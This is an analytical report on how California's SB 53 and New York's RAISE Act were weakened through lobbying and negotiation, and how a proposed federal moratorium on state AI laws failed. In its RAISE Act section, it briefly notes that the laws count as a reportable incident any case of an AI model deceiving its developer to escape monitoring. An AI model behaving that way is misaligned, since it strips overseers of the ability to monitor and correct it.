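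Wiener also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general update which developers the law covered. This too departed from the expert report and from the wishes of the bill's sponsors. The Secure AI Project and its allies had praised the provision as a way to keep up with the technology, in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Dropping it gave companies more certainty about who would have to comply, which may be why he did it.

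### How did Wiener's case change?

After the 2024 veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 1047 as protection against cyberattacks, weapons and "automated crime". Wiener said that "massive corporations" were making decisions affecting "the future of the planet", and that California should act "before a catastrophe occurs".

A year later, Newsom said "we have a responsibility to support" innovation while adopting guardrails "to understand and reduce risk", according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The announcement has a section on "California's AI dominance" but doesn't mention weapons or catastrophes. It presents CalCompute as the law's contribution to innovation.

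Some of this difference is because Wiener was protesting a veto in 2024 and sharing a success with the governor in 2025. The bills' legislative findings are a fairer comparison. Both bills begin with nearly the same praise for California's companies and universities, so the concern for innovation was not new. SB 1047's findings then turn to weapons of mass destruction. SB 53's findings discuss transparency much more, stating that it can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust", and first mention "catastrophic risks" in the tenth of 16 points.

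SB 53 still addresses mass deaths, enormous damage and loss of control. Wiener kept the catastrophe framing in the law but relied on it less when he promoted the law. He also didn't answer the race argument with one of his own, as neither his statement nor the law's findings mention China. The closest the governor's announcement came to a race argument was a statement by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar that AI policy should continue "keeping America at the forefront of technology".

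### Which companies and trade groups still objected?

Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, still called federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". Meta, which had criticized SB 1047 to the end, called the new law "a positive step". SB 53 had dropped the SB 1047 rules that most threatened Meta's open models.

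The main trade groups opposed both bills. On September 9, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed eight opponents of SB 53, including CalChamber, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association. After the signing, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group said it would keep working to prevent "undue burdens on the most innovative companies in the world".

That list did not include OpenAI and a16z, two of SB 1047's most prominent critics, or Google and Meta. Their absence suggests a quieter fight than in 2024, but it doesn't show that they supported the bill. The list was incomplete, since it omitted Chamber of Progress even though the same document quoted its letter at length. Companies could also object through trade groups, as some had done with SB 1047.

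### Why did Newsom sign it?

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that California could offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". He credited the expert report with showing how to "balance innovation with public safety". He mentioned national security but not China or companies leaving the state.

Governor Newsom also asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any future federal standards that protected the public at least as well. SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. That provision partly addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, which OpenAI had made against SB 1047, but it doesn't cover the safety frameworks that developers must publish.

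Newsom's veto message had said that 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies were in California. His office repeated the figure when he signed SB 53, and this time he said the state had "proven" that it could regulate while its AI industry thrived. The figure couldn't show this for frontier AI rules because SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

The failure of the federal moratorium that July made SB 53 worth signing, because the moratorium would probably have left the law with little effect. The failure may also have given Newsom a political reason to act. *California Enacts Landmark AI Safety Law, Setting National Precedent* contrasted the law with the Trump administration's attempt to block state rules, and described Newsom as Trump's most forceful Democratic critic. But the lack of a federal frontier AI law doesn't by itself explain why he signed, since there was none in 2024 either, when he vetoed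 SB 1047.

A split in the industry at most partly explains why SB 53 became law. Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 in 2024, and Newsom still vetoed it. Meta's change of position was newer and more striking, but its public praise for SB 53 is known only from coverage of the signing. Meta may have reassured Newsom in private, or it may have just accepted a law it found tolerable.

The expert report probably mattered more. Newsom had commissioned it, and Li's involvement made it harder to claim that only people afraid of AI wanted regulation. The report's influence explains why SB 53 relies on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not the loss of the audits or of the power to update the thresholds.

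The most convincing explanation is that SB 53's lighter requirements left out what Newsom and the companies had objected to most. Because the law lets companies release what they like, it gives open-source developers, whom Newsom had worried about before his veto, much less to fear. His staff's involvement also mattered. Wiener, who had complained in 2024 that the governor's criticisms came too late, now thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". The two explanations are hard to separate, because the governor's office took part in the talks that removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold. Nobody has said publicly whether Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 without those changes.

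## What did New York's RAISE Act lose between passage and law?

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. By the time the final text became law in March 2026, the bill had lost its ban on unsafe releases, its rule on distilled models and its spending test for who must comply, and its maximum fines had been cut by 90 percent. Most of this happened in December 2025, when Governor Hochul proposed replacing the bill with SB 53's text. The sponsors kept a short deadline for reporting incidents and secured the creation of a new state office.

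### Why could Hochul rewrite a bill that had already passed?

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill that has passed, whereas Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as it stood. In a chapter amendment, the governor signs the bill that legislators passed, and their leaders introduce a second bill with the changes she wants. No law requires legislators to pass the second bill, but no legislature has yet broken such a deal, according to MultiState. It estimated that Hochul had changed about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any earlier governor.

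The governor also controls when she acts on a bill. She has 10 days, not counting Sundays, while the legislature is in session and 30 days when it isn't. But by custom legislators don't send her a bill until she asks for it, and a bill dies if she ignores it until the end of the year. She can therefore wait until December to present her changes, leaving the sponsors only days to argue.

Opponents who had lost in both houses got six more months and had to persuade only Governor Hochul. After Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, which nobody could have counted on in June, they could ask her for a milder law that another Democratic governor had approved, an easier request than a veto.

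### Four versions of the bill

The first two columns below show the bill as the New York State Legislature printed it in March 2025 and as it passed in June. The December column relies on anonymous descriptions from people who had read Hochul's proposal, as reported in Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* and an article by Dayen in The American Prospect. The last column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

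| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, with at least one costing over $5 million | Developers that spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the proposal |
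| Distilled models | Count as frontier models | Count if they cost over $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None, as in SB 53 | None |
| Releases with unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Not reported | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if someone might die | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
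| Largest fines | 5% of total computing cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office | No | No | Not reported | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

Legislators removed the audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it reached Hochul. Cooley lists both among the 2026 amendment's deletions, but the June text contained neither.

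### What changed before the vote?

Nine trade groups, think tanks and individuals, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, had written to legislative leaders against the bill as introduced. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, argued that annual audits would burden new developers most, that fines linked to computing costs punished research, and that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models. It also objected that the bill applied to companies with no tie to New York.

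The June text at least partly conceded every point. Legislators dropped the audits, replaced the percentage fines with fixed ones, and restricted the bill to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. They also limited a developer's responsibility for harm inflicted by someone else to cases where its own conduct was a substantial factor, the harm was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. The coalition may have prompted these changes, but so may the companies themselves. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said that he had shown the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and that some had offered "very substantive engagement".

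The coalition misdescribed the bill in some of its complaints. It warned that companies would need official approval before a release, which the bill never required. It also objected to fines based on "personnel headcount", but the only per-employee fine was up to $10,000, charged to a company for each worker it had silenced or punished for reporting a danger.

The switch to fixed fines did little for the startups on whose behalf the coalition wrote, because it raised the maximum fine for a first violation by any developer that had spent less than $200 million on computing. For a developer that had spent $100 million, the maximum rose from $5 million in the March text to $10 million in the June text. For one that had spent $1 billion, it fell from $50 million to $10 million.

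### The campaign for a veto

After June, the opponents turned to Hochul and the public. On its web page *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by a16z, asked New Yorkers to demand a veto. It warned that the bill would crush small startups, drive businesses out of the state and put "hundreds of thousands of New York jobs" at risk. The jobs figure is hard to believe, because the AI Alliance, which also opposed the bill, counted just over 40,000 AI or AI-related jobs in New York City.

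The group's most important argument was that the $100 million threshold added up a company's costs over its entire life, including all the research behind a model, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". The threshold did add up costs over a company's lifetime, but it included only computing for the final training run of each frontier model, so a startup that never trained one would have had no costs that counted toward the threshold.

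The test for distilled models caused more confusion. Both groups told readers that the bill would reach developers or models at just $5 million. In the June text, a model distilled from one that passed the main test did count as a frontier model if it cost that much. But the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that only distilled other companies' models would have needed to make about 20 of them, at a little over $5 million each, before the bill applied to it.

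The AI Alliance focused on research and open models. It predicted that corporate laboratories might move their research out of New York or stop working with the state's universities, because the bill exempted academic research but not the companies involved in it. Neither step would have helped the companies much, because a company that offered its model to New Yorkers would have had the same duties wherever it did its research and whoever its partners were. The Alliance also claimed that the bill had no exception for research and development, but the duties began when a company deployed a model, and the bill's definition of deployment excluded training and evaluation.

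The Alliance's complaint about open models was better founded, because the June text's release ban, like SB 1047's, would have been hardest on developers that publish their weights. The Alliance reported that 71 percent of startups in New York City built applications. The bill probably would not have regulated most of them directly, but the ban could still have affected them, because many applications depend on somebody else's model.

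Chamber of Progress and NetChoice also asked Hochul for a veto. In a letter that Transformer quoted, Chamber of Progress said the bill lacked a clear rationale and "any demonstrated urgency". Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, disputed the claim that companies were already doing enough. He said they had made safety promises to the White House in 2023 and then released models without publishing the results of safety checks.

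### Where did China come in?

China was mostly absent from the arguments aimed at New Yorkers. The American Innovators Network didn't mention it on its web page, and neither did the coalition in its letter. The AI Alliance came closest, arguing that the bill would penalize well-funded American developers and leave out smaller foreign ones that spent less on computing. It also claimed that foreign developers were out of scope, which contradicts its statement that the bill applied to any covered model deployed in New York.

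The explicit race argument came from Leading the Future, a political committee that was opposing Bores's run for Congress and was funded by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee cited the RAISE Act as an example of state rules that would hold the country back and "open the door for China to win the global race", according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. That argument was more useful to a committee raising money for national elections than to a group writing to people in Albany about local jobs.

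Even so, the committee's first advertisement against Bores, in the second week of December, warned that the bill would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe", according to Dayen. The primary was still many months away, and Lapowsky inferred from the timing that the committee may also have had Hochul in mind. Hochul sent the legislature her proposal that same week.

### What did Hochul propose, and what did the sponsors win back?

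On Tuesday, December 9, Hochul returned the bill with its entire text crossed out and replaced, almost word for word, with SB 53's. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, declined to discuss the details. The three accounts agree on the main changes and fit the law that followed, so there is little reason to doubt them, but they differ on incident reporting. Axios reported that the proposal no longer required companies to report security incidents, whereas Dayen reported that it gave them 15 days. SB 53 requires such reports, so the person who spoke to Axios probably meant that fewer incidents would count.

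One source told Lapowsky that the message was "take it or leave it", but ten days later the sponsors had won better terms. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* credits the legislators with restoring the 72-hour deadline, which also applies when a company only has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. They also changed some of California's wording, so that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk rather than how it approaches it.

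Far fewer events now trigger the reporting deadline, so it matters less than it seems to. Under the June text, a company had to report the theft of a model's weights if it clearly raised the risk of mass harm. The final law copies SB 53's definition, which counts the theft only if it leads to death or injury. An incident also counts, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely.

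The new office was the sponsors' biggest gain. It can write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements. California's agency has no such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs. In a letter that Tech Oversight (2025) published a week before the signing, parents had urged Hochul to approve the June text, partly because it did "not create a new bureaucracy". The final act created the office but left out the rules that had led the parents to support the June text.

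The office can ask companies for more information, but the act gives it no power to stop a release. The June text had also required "appropriate safeguards" against mass harm and let the attorney general ask a court to halt a violation. Neither provision is in the final act, though other state laws may still allow such a lawsuit.

The final law is broader than the June text in a few respects, because it copies SB 53's lower casualty threshold and its basic duties for frontier developers with little revenue.

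Hochul signed the June text on December 19. The Senate passed its replacement by 58 votes to 1 on January 28, the Assembly followed on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Legislators were keeping their side of the deal, so the lopsided vote doesn't show that they preferred the weaker law. The June text was set to take effect 90 days after the December signing, so the stricter version was apparently in force for about a week in March.

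### How did each side describe the result?

Before the deal, Bores blamed the rewrite on pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. After it, he said the sponsors had "moved it beyond SB 53" and shown that California's law was only a first step. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country" and said he and his colleagues had defeated an attempt by technology investors to write their own rules. Calling it the strongest is defensible if the comparison is with SB 53, though California protects whistleblowers at AI companies and New York's act does not.

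The industry was also pleased. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said having the two states together was "a big step in the right direction", but repeated that a single federal standard would be better. Hochul wrote that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation".

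Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Bores was running for Congress on his record and needed a law to cite, and the companies had an interest in presenting SB 53 as the natural limit for other states. One of Lapowsky's sources thought Hochul's original proposal was hardly different from a veto, because large developers already had the same duties in California. That was roughly right about the proposal but is too harsh on the final law, which has its own regulator and a much shorter deadline.

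### Why did she rewrite it?

Hochul's official reason for the changes, given in her signing memo, was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She described the changes as clarifications and signed "on the basis of this agreement" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

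The complaint about vagueness has some merit. The June text never defined an "unreasonable risk" or an "appropriate" safeguard, and Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable". But vagueness can't explain the whole rewrite. The original threshold of $100 million in computing costs was no vaguer than the $500 million in revenue that replaced it, and the $10 million fine was also clear. Clarifying the ban didn't require removing it.

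Of the changes, the revenue test best fits the innovation argument, because it spares startups that train a frontier model before they have any sales. Transformer suggested that Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever's company, might be one. Devoe also said Hochul had been "at the forefront of the innovation economy". But Hochul did not cite startups or jobs as her reason for the changes, and the revenue test came with the California text.

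The race argument explains even less, because the rewrite made it easier for Chinese developers to escape the law. Supporters of the June text had meant its rule on distilled models to reach companies like DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that the proposal "let China off the hook". This was an exaggeration too, since the June text would have covered DeepSeek only if it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. But a governor mainly worried about China would hardly have replaced the spending test with a revenue test, which many Chinese developers would find easier to stay under.

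The lobbying was extensive. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The AI Alliance, whose members included universities and technology companies, spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on a campaign that may have reached more than two million people, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

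The donations are harder to interpret because they came from both sides. Dayen reported that Ron Conway, the investor whom some people blamed for the veto of SB 1047, held a fundraiser for Hochul, and so did Tech:NYC. Bores also held one, which raised $250,000 for her campaign. Dayen's unnamed sources suspected that she had delayed the bill to collect donations from both sides. Devoe replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions". Totals for each side would help show whether money decided the matter, but none is public for Conway's or Tech:NYC's events.

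The weakest explanation is that the super PAC frightened Hochul. One person who had read the proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," but that person was anonymous and guessing at her motives. The advertisement appeared in the same week as the proposal, so it had little time to influence it, although Leading the Future had announced in November that it would go after Bores. Hochul faced her own election in 2026 and could have taken the threat to Bores as a warning without seeing the advertisement.

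Hochul sent her proposed text two days before President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11, so the order can't have directly prompted her proposal. Trump had already said he would sign one, so she may have wanted a law that was easier to defend, or one that California would have to defend alongside her. But negotiations after the order made the bill stricter than her proposal. If the order affected the outcome at all, it may have made a veto more embarrassing for Hochul, a Democrat who was attacking Trump for doing nothing about AI.

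The wish to match California is the best-supported explanation for the changes, and the main evidence is the text of the law itself. Hochul also praised the law for creating a common benchmark, and a representative of Tech:NYC had publicly asked for a bill closer to SB 53. Hochul may have gone further than Tech:NYC wanted, since Lapowsky's sources said the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's own wording. Tech:NYC declined to comment on that.

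But the wish to match California explains the law's wording better than it explains Hochul's motive. If she had kept the release ban and copied the rest, companies could still have used most of the same paperwork in both states. She also accepted a different deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a registration system, so uniformity wasn't her overriding concern. Most likely, she wanted to sign a safety law without a fight with the industry, which had already come to tolerate SB 53's text. Lobbying probably made using that text more attractive. No public document shows which company or donor, if any, persuaded her.

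### Did the rewrite settle the matter?

By September 2026, Hochul wanted more regulation. She announced the new office's first full-time employee and suggested that New York might need to require a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement two years earlier. When reporters asked whether she regretted weakening the RAISE Act, she didn't answer directly but said there was room to strengthen it in the next session, according to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*.

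Gounardes had already introduced two bills that would do so. One would require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits, a requirement the legislature had removed from his RAISE bill. The other would have the state set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Both were still in committee in September.

Large developers must register with New York by January 1, 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. On the same day, an Illinois law that, unlike New York's, requires independent audits will also begin to apply to them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. So copying California's text in New York didn't stop Illinois from requiring more.

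## How was the China race used to argue for a ban on state AI laws, and why did the Senate reject it?

In May 2025, while New York's legislators were still debating the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. They argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down and help China win the AI race. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Most opponents objected that the ban would suspend laws protecting children, artists and consumers, and that Congress had passed nothing to replace them. They did not address the argument about China.

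### What did Cruz and the AI companies say in May?

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on May 8 called "Winning the AI Race". His witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Lima-Strong (2025) published the exchange in *Transcript*.

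Cruz opened the hearing by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race". He offered a choice between the light regulation of the early internet and the "command and control policies of Europe", and said President Biden's executive order on AI had inspired similar efforts in state legislatures. After the hearing he called the consequences of losing to China "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Supporters of SB 1047 had also used that word to describe what AI might do.

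Cruz used SB 1047 as his example of a state copying Europe. He said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created "a California DMV for AI model registration". In fact, both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins before Newsom vetoed it, and it would not have required companies to get state approval before releasing a model.

He then asked how badly a "prior approval" process like Europe's would hurt the United States in the race. Altman said it would be "disastrous", but most of the dangers he listed were limits on training data, data centers and chip manufacturing, which SB 1047 did not impose. He also worried about rules that would stop companies from building products people want, an objection that does apply to the bill's ban on unsafe releases. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, replied that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval.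 Altman told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, connected state laws to China most directly. She said the American lead had shrunk to about six months while states including California and Texas considered burdensome AI rules, and asked Altman how a patchwork of state laws would affect competitiveness. He said he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation", and asked for "one federal framework that is light touch". None of the other witnesses disagreed.

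Cruz ended by asking whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for state regulation "or some form of federal preemption", which are different policies. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but that one federal approach sounded great. Smith wanted the federal government to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews", which is closer to what SB 1047's supporters wanted than to an absence of rules. Neither man clearly endorsed ten years without rules.

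When the witnesses discussed what would decide the race, they talked far more about electricity, chips and skilled workers than about state AI laws. Altman said that if the country got infrastructure wrong, nothing else would help. Smith said Microsoft usually got its state and local building permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. Democrats also used the race to argue for their own priorities. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico argued that President Trump's proposed cuts to research would destroy the country's competitive advantage.

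### What would the House have banned?

Three days later, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text of the moratorium as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium covered much more than frontier models. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*.

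Guthrie said the wording came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and other members of the House's AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed the idea in May 2024 as a "learning period," though his version would have limited burdensome new federal rules as well as state ones.

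Both Thierer and Cruz cited the internet as a precedent. Cruz said Congress had passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, and he credited the government's light touch with the investment boom that followed. The moratorium initially lasted three years, and Congress later extended it. It was also much narrower than the proposed ban on state AI laws, since it blocked certain taxes and left states free to enforce consumer protection laws online. Preventing a state from enforcing a safety law may leave injured residents with no remedy, whereas postponing a tax reduces the state's revenue.

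Guthrie's committee voted 29 to 24 against an amendment to remove the moratorium. The House passed the whole budget bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present, according to MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*.

### How did "patchwork" connect startups to China?

Opponents of SB 1047 had warned in 2024 that startups would leave California for states like Texas, which would have hurt California without helping China. The argument against a patchwork of state laws has a clearer link to China. If every state writes its own rules, a company can't escape them by moving, because it still has customers in the other states. The rules would then burden the whole American industry and benefit its foreign rivals.

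At a House hearing on May 21, Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, said heavy-handed rules might ensure that "the next great American company never makes it", and that the country then risked ceding its leadership to China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group backed by Meta, made a similar argument after the Senate vote. He predicted that American innovation would be "buried under a patchwork of red tape", and added, "And China will be the one that benefits", according to Axios.

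Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, contrasted a divided United States with China, which he said had "coordinated national strategies". StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* quotes him warning against "a patchwork of conflicting state regulations". But China's national approach includes regulation, such as security assessments for some chatbots, so his comparison is a better argument for coordination than for having no rules.

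The evidence for a patchwork of state AI laws was mostly the number of bills introduced. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. But most bills never pass, and the states had enacted only dozens of AI laws in 2024 and 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025).

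Those dozens of laws could still be a nuisance to small companies. Thierer asked the House to imagine an entrepreneur facing hundreds of different legal definitions, and some state laws did apply to ordinary businesses. Colorado's, for example, covers companies that use AI to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The innovation argument was therefore stronger against the patchwork of state laws than against SB 1047, which exempted nearly all startups.

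The race argument was weaker because a hiring law or a ban on election deepfakes can cost a company money but doesn't delay the training of OpenAI's next model. Laws on frontier models were the most likely to cause such a delay, and no state had one in force in May 2025. The patchwork argument therefore combined the burden of one set of laws with the possible national security danger of another.

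### What was Europe a warning against?

Cruz told the hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that America's was now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed the difference to technology and shale oil and gas. He also said that European companies received only 6 percent of global AI startup funding, and that a European Commission report blamed regulation.

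These figures fit the claim that regulation has held European technology back, but they can't show how much of the gap regulation caused. Europe's AI Act dates from 2024, so it can't explain any of the gap that opened before then. Cruz himself attributes part of the gap to shale.

Altman gave a more direct example, a running joke at OpenAI about announcing a great new product that was "not available in the EU" because a model has to go through a long process there first. This is good evidence that rules can make customers wait. But OpenAI had already built the products, so the delay cost it European sales without stopping its research. A strict state law might similarly leave Californians waiting for a model while the United States kept its technical lead.

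Europe is an odd warning against a patchwork, because the AI Act is one law for the whole European Union. If it has hurt European companies, uniform rules can do as much damage as conflicting ones. Intrator's complaint about rules that differ between European countries better supports the case for uniformity. Joyce treated restrictive rules and conflicting rules as one problem when he compared the AI Act, which he called "overly complex and restrictive", to the mixture of American state laws.

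### Did the argument support a ban without a national standard?

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports any uniform rule, strict or lenient. A ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them would also resolve that complaint, because all fifty states would be alike in having no rules. The China race argument supports having few rules, whoever writes them. Someone who accepts both arguments could reasonably want either a light federal law or no law at all.

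The companies at the hearing asked for the first. A uniform rule alone wouldn't have satisfied them, since Altman rejected prior approval at any level of government.

The ban's House sponsors also said they wanted a federal law. Guthrie said, "We know we have to have a national standard", but admitted that Congress didn't have one yet. Obernolte said that nobody believed AI should be unregulated or wanted the ban to last ten years, and that he would love to see it last "months, not years". A ban shorter than ten years would have fit those aims better. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported a pause but preferred two to four years.

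A ten-year limit can be defended because it would have protected companies if Congress was slow, and Congress could have ended the ban early by passing a law. In a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute called the limit a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of getting it fast. But a long ban would also have made Congress less likely to act, because AI companies would have had little reason to press for a federal law while state laws were suspended.

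Congress's record supported opponents' case. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, noted that Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate social media and privacy, and predicted a ten-year regulatory vacuum. Kim Schrier, a Democratic representative from Washington state, told Republicans they should pass national protections before overriding the states. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told StateScoop that he might have supported preemption alongside a good federal standard, but that the mere promise of one was "completely unreasonable".

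Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the bill would end the chaos of 50 state laws "by creating a single national standard for AI". The bill contained no such standard and would only have stopped the states from enforcing their own AI laws.

### How did a budget rule reshape the ban?

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Republicans therefore put the moratorium into a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike provisions from such a bill if they don't affect the budget, or if their effect on it is merely incidental to some other purpose. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule.

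A ban on state AI laws is a regulation, and its connection to the bill's spending was thin. Obernolte argued that the ban would "safeguard" $500 million that the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with AI. Even Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who argued against "a patchwork of 50 states", said he was unsure the ban could get through Senate procedure, according to Fortune (2025).

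Cruz tried to solve the problem by making the ban a condition of federal funding. His June text would have required states to comply to get money from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that extends high-speed internet to places without it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The parliamentarian first cleared his approach, then reopened her review. On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that she had decided the condition could apply only to a new $500 million fund for AI deployment, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

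| Version in 2025 | Length | Whom it would bind | Money a state could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May | 10 years | Every state | None |
| Senate, early June | 10 years | States that wanted the broadband money | Share of $42.45 billion |
| Senate, after June 27 | 10 years | States that wanted the new AI money | Share of $500 million |
| Blackburn and Cruz, June 29 | 5 years, with exceptions | States that wanted the new AI money | Share of $500 million |

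Divided evenly among 50 states, the broadband program comes to about $850 million per state, and the AI fund to $10 million. Few states could have turned down $850 million, but California and New York could easily have given up $10 million to keep their AI laws. The version that satisfied the parliamentarian might therefore have left in place the frontier AI laws that worried people who feared losing the race with China.

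Many opponents didn't believe the penalty had become so small. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said his revised language still held the full $42 billion "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025). Axios reported that this fear spread quickly among advocacy groups and brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian.

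The Byrd rule also helps explain why the ban came without a national standard. A federal safety law for AI would have had no real budget purpose either, so Republicans probably couldn't have put one in the same bill. They would have had to pass it separately, with Democratic votes.

### Who opposed the ban, and on what grounds?

Some opponents argued that the moratorium would put children at risk. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued a chatbot company that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The argument also appealed to conservatives. Cochrane made it on the Fox News website (2025, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*).

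The country music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI copies of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep the law. The eastern branch of the Writers Guild of America asked people to call their senators, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

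**Consumer protection.** Forty state attorneys general called the proposal "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". More than 260 legislators, from all 50 states, warned about deepfake scams and discrimination by algorithms. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed dozens of laws that states might no longer be able to enforce, including privacy rules in 17 states, bans on software that helps landlords set rents, and election deepfake laws in Montana and Arizona. Cantwell wanted the ban to look as broad as possible, but she marked some examples as uncertain, and the House text supports most of the rest.

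Thierer replied that states could still use their general laws on civil rights, defective products and deceptive business practices. They could have, but those laws often don't cover the problems AI laws were written to address. He also described the moratorium as applying to new state rules, but the House text would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws too.

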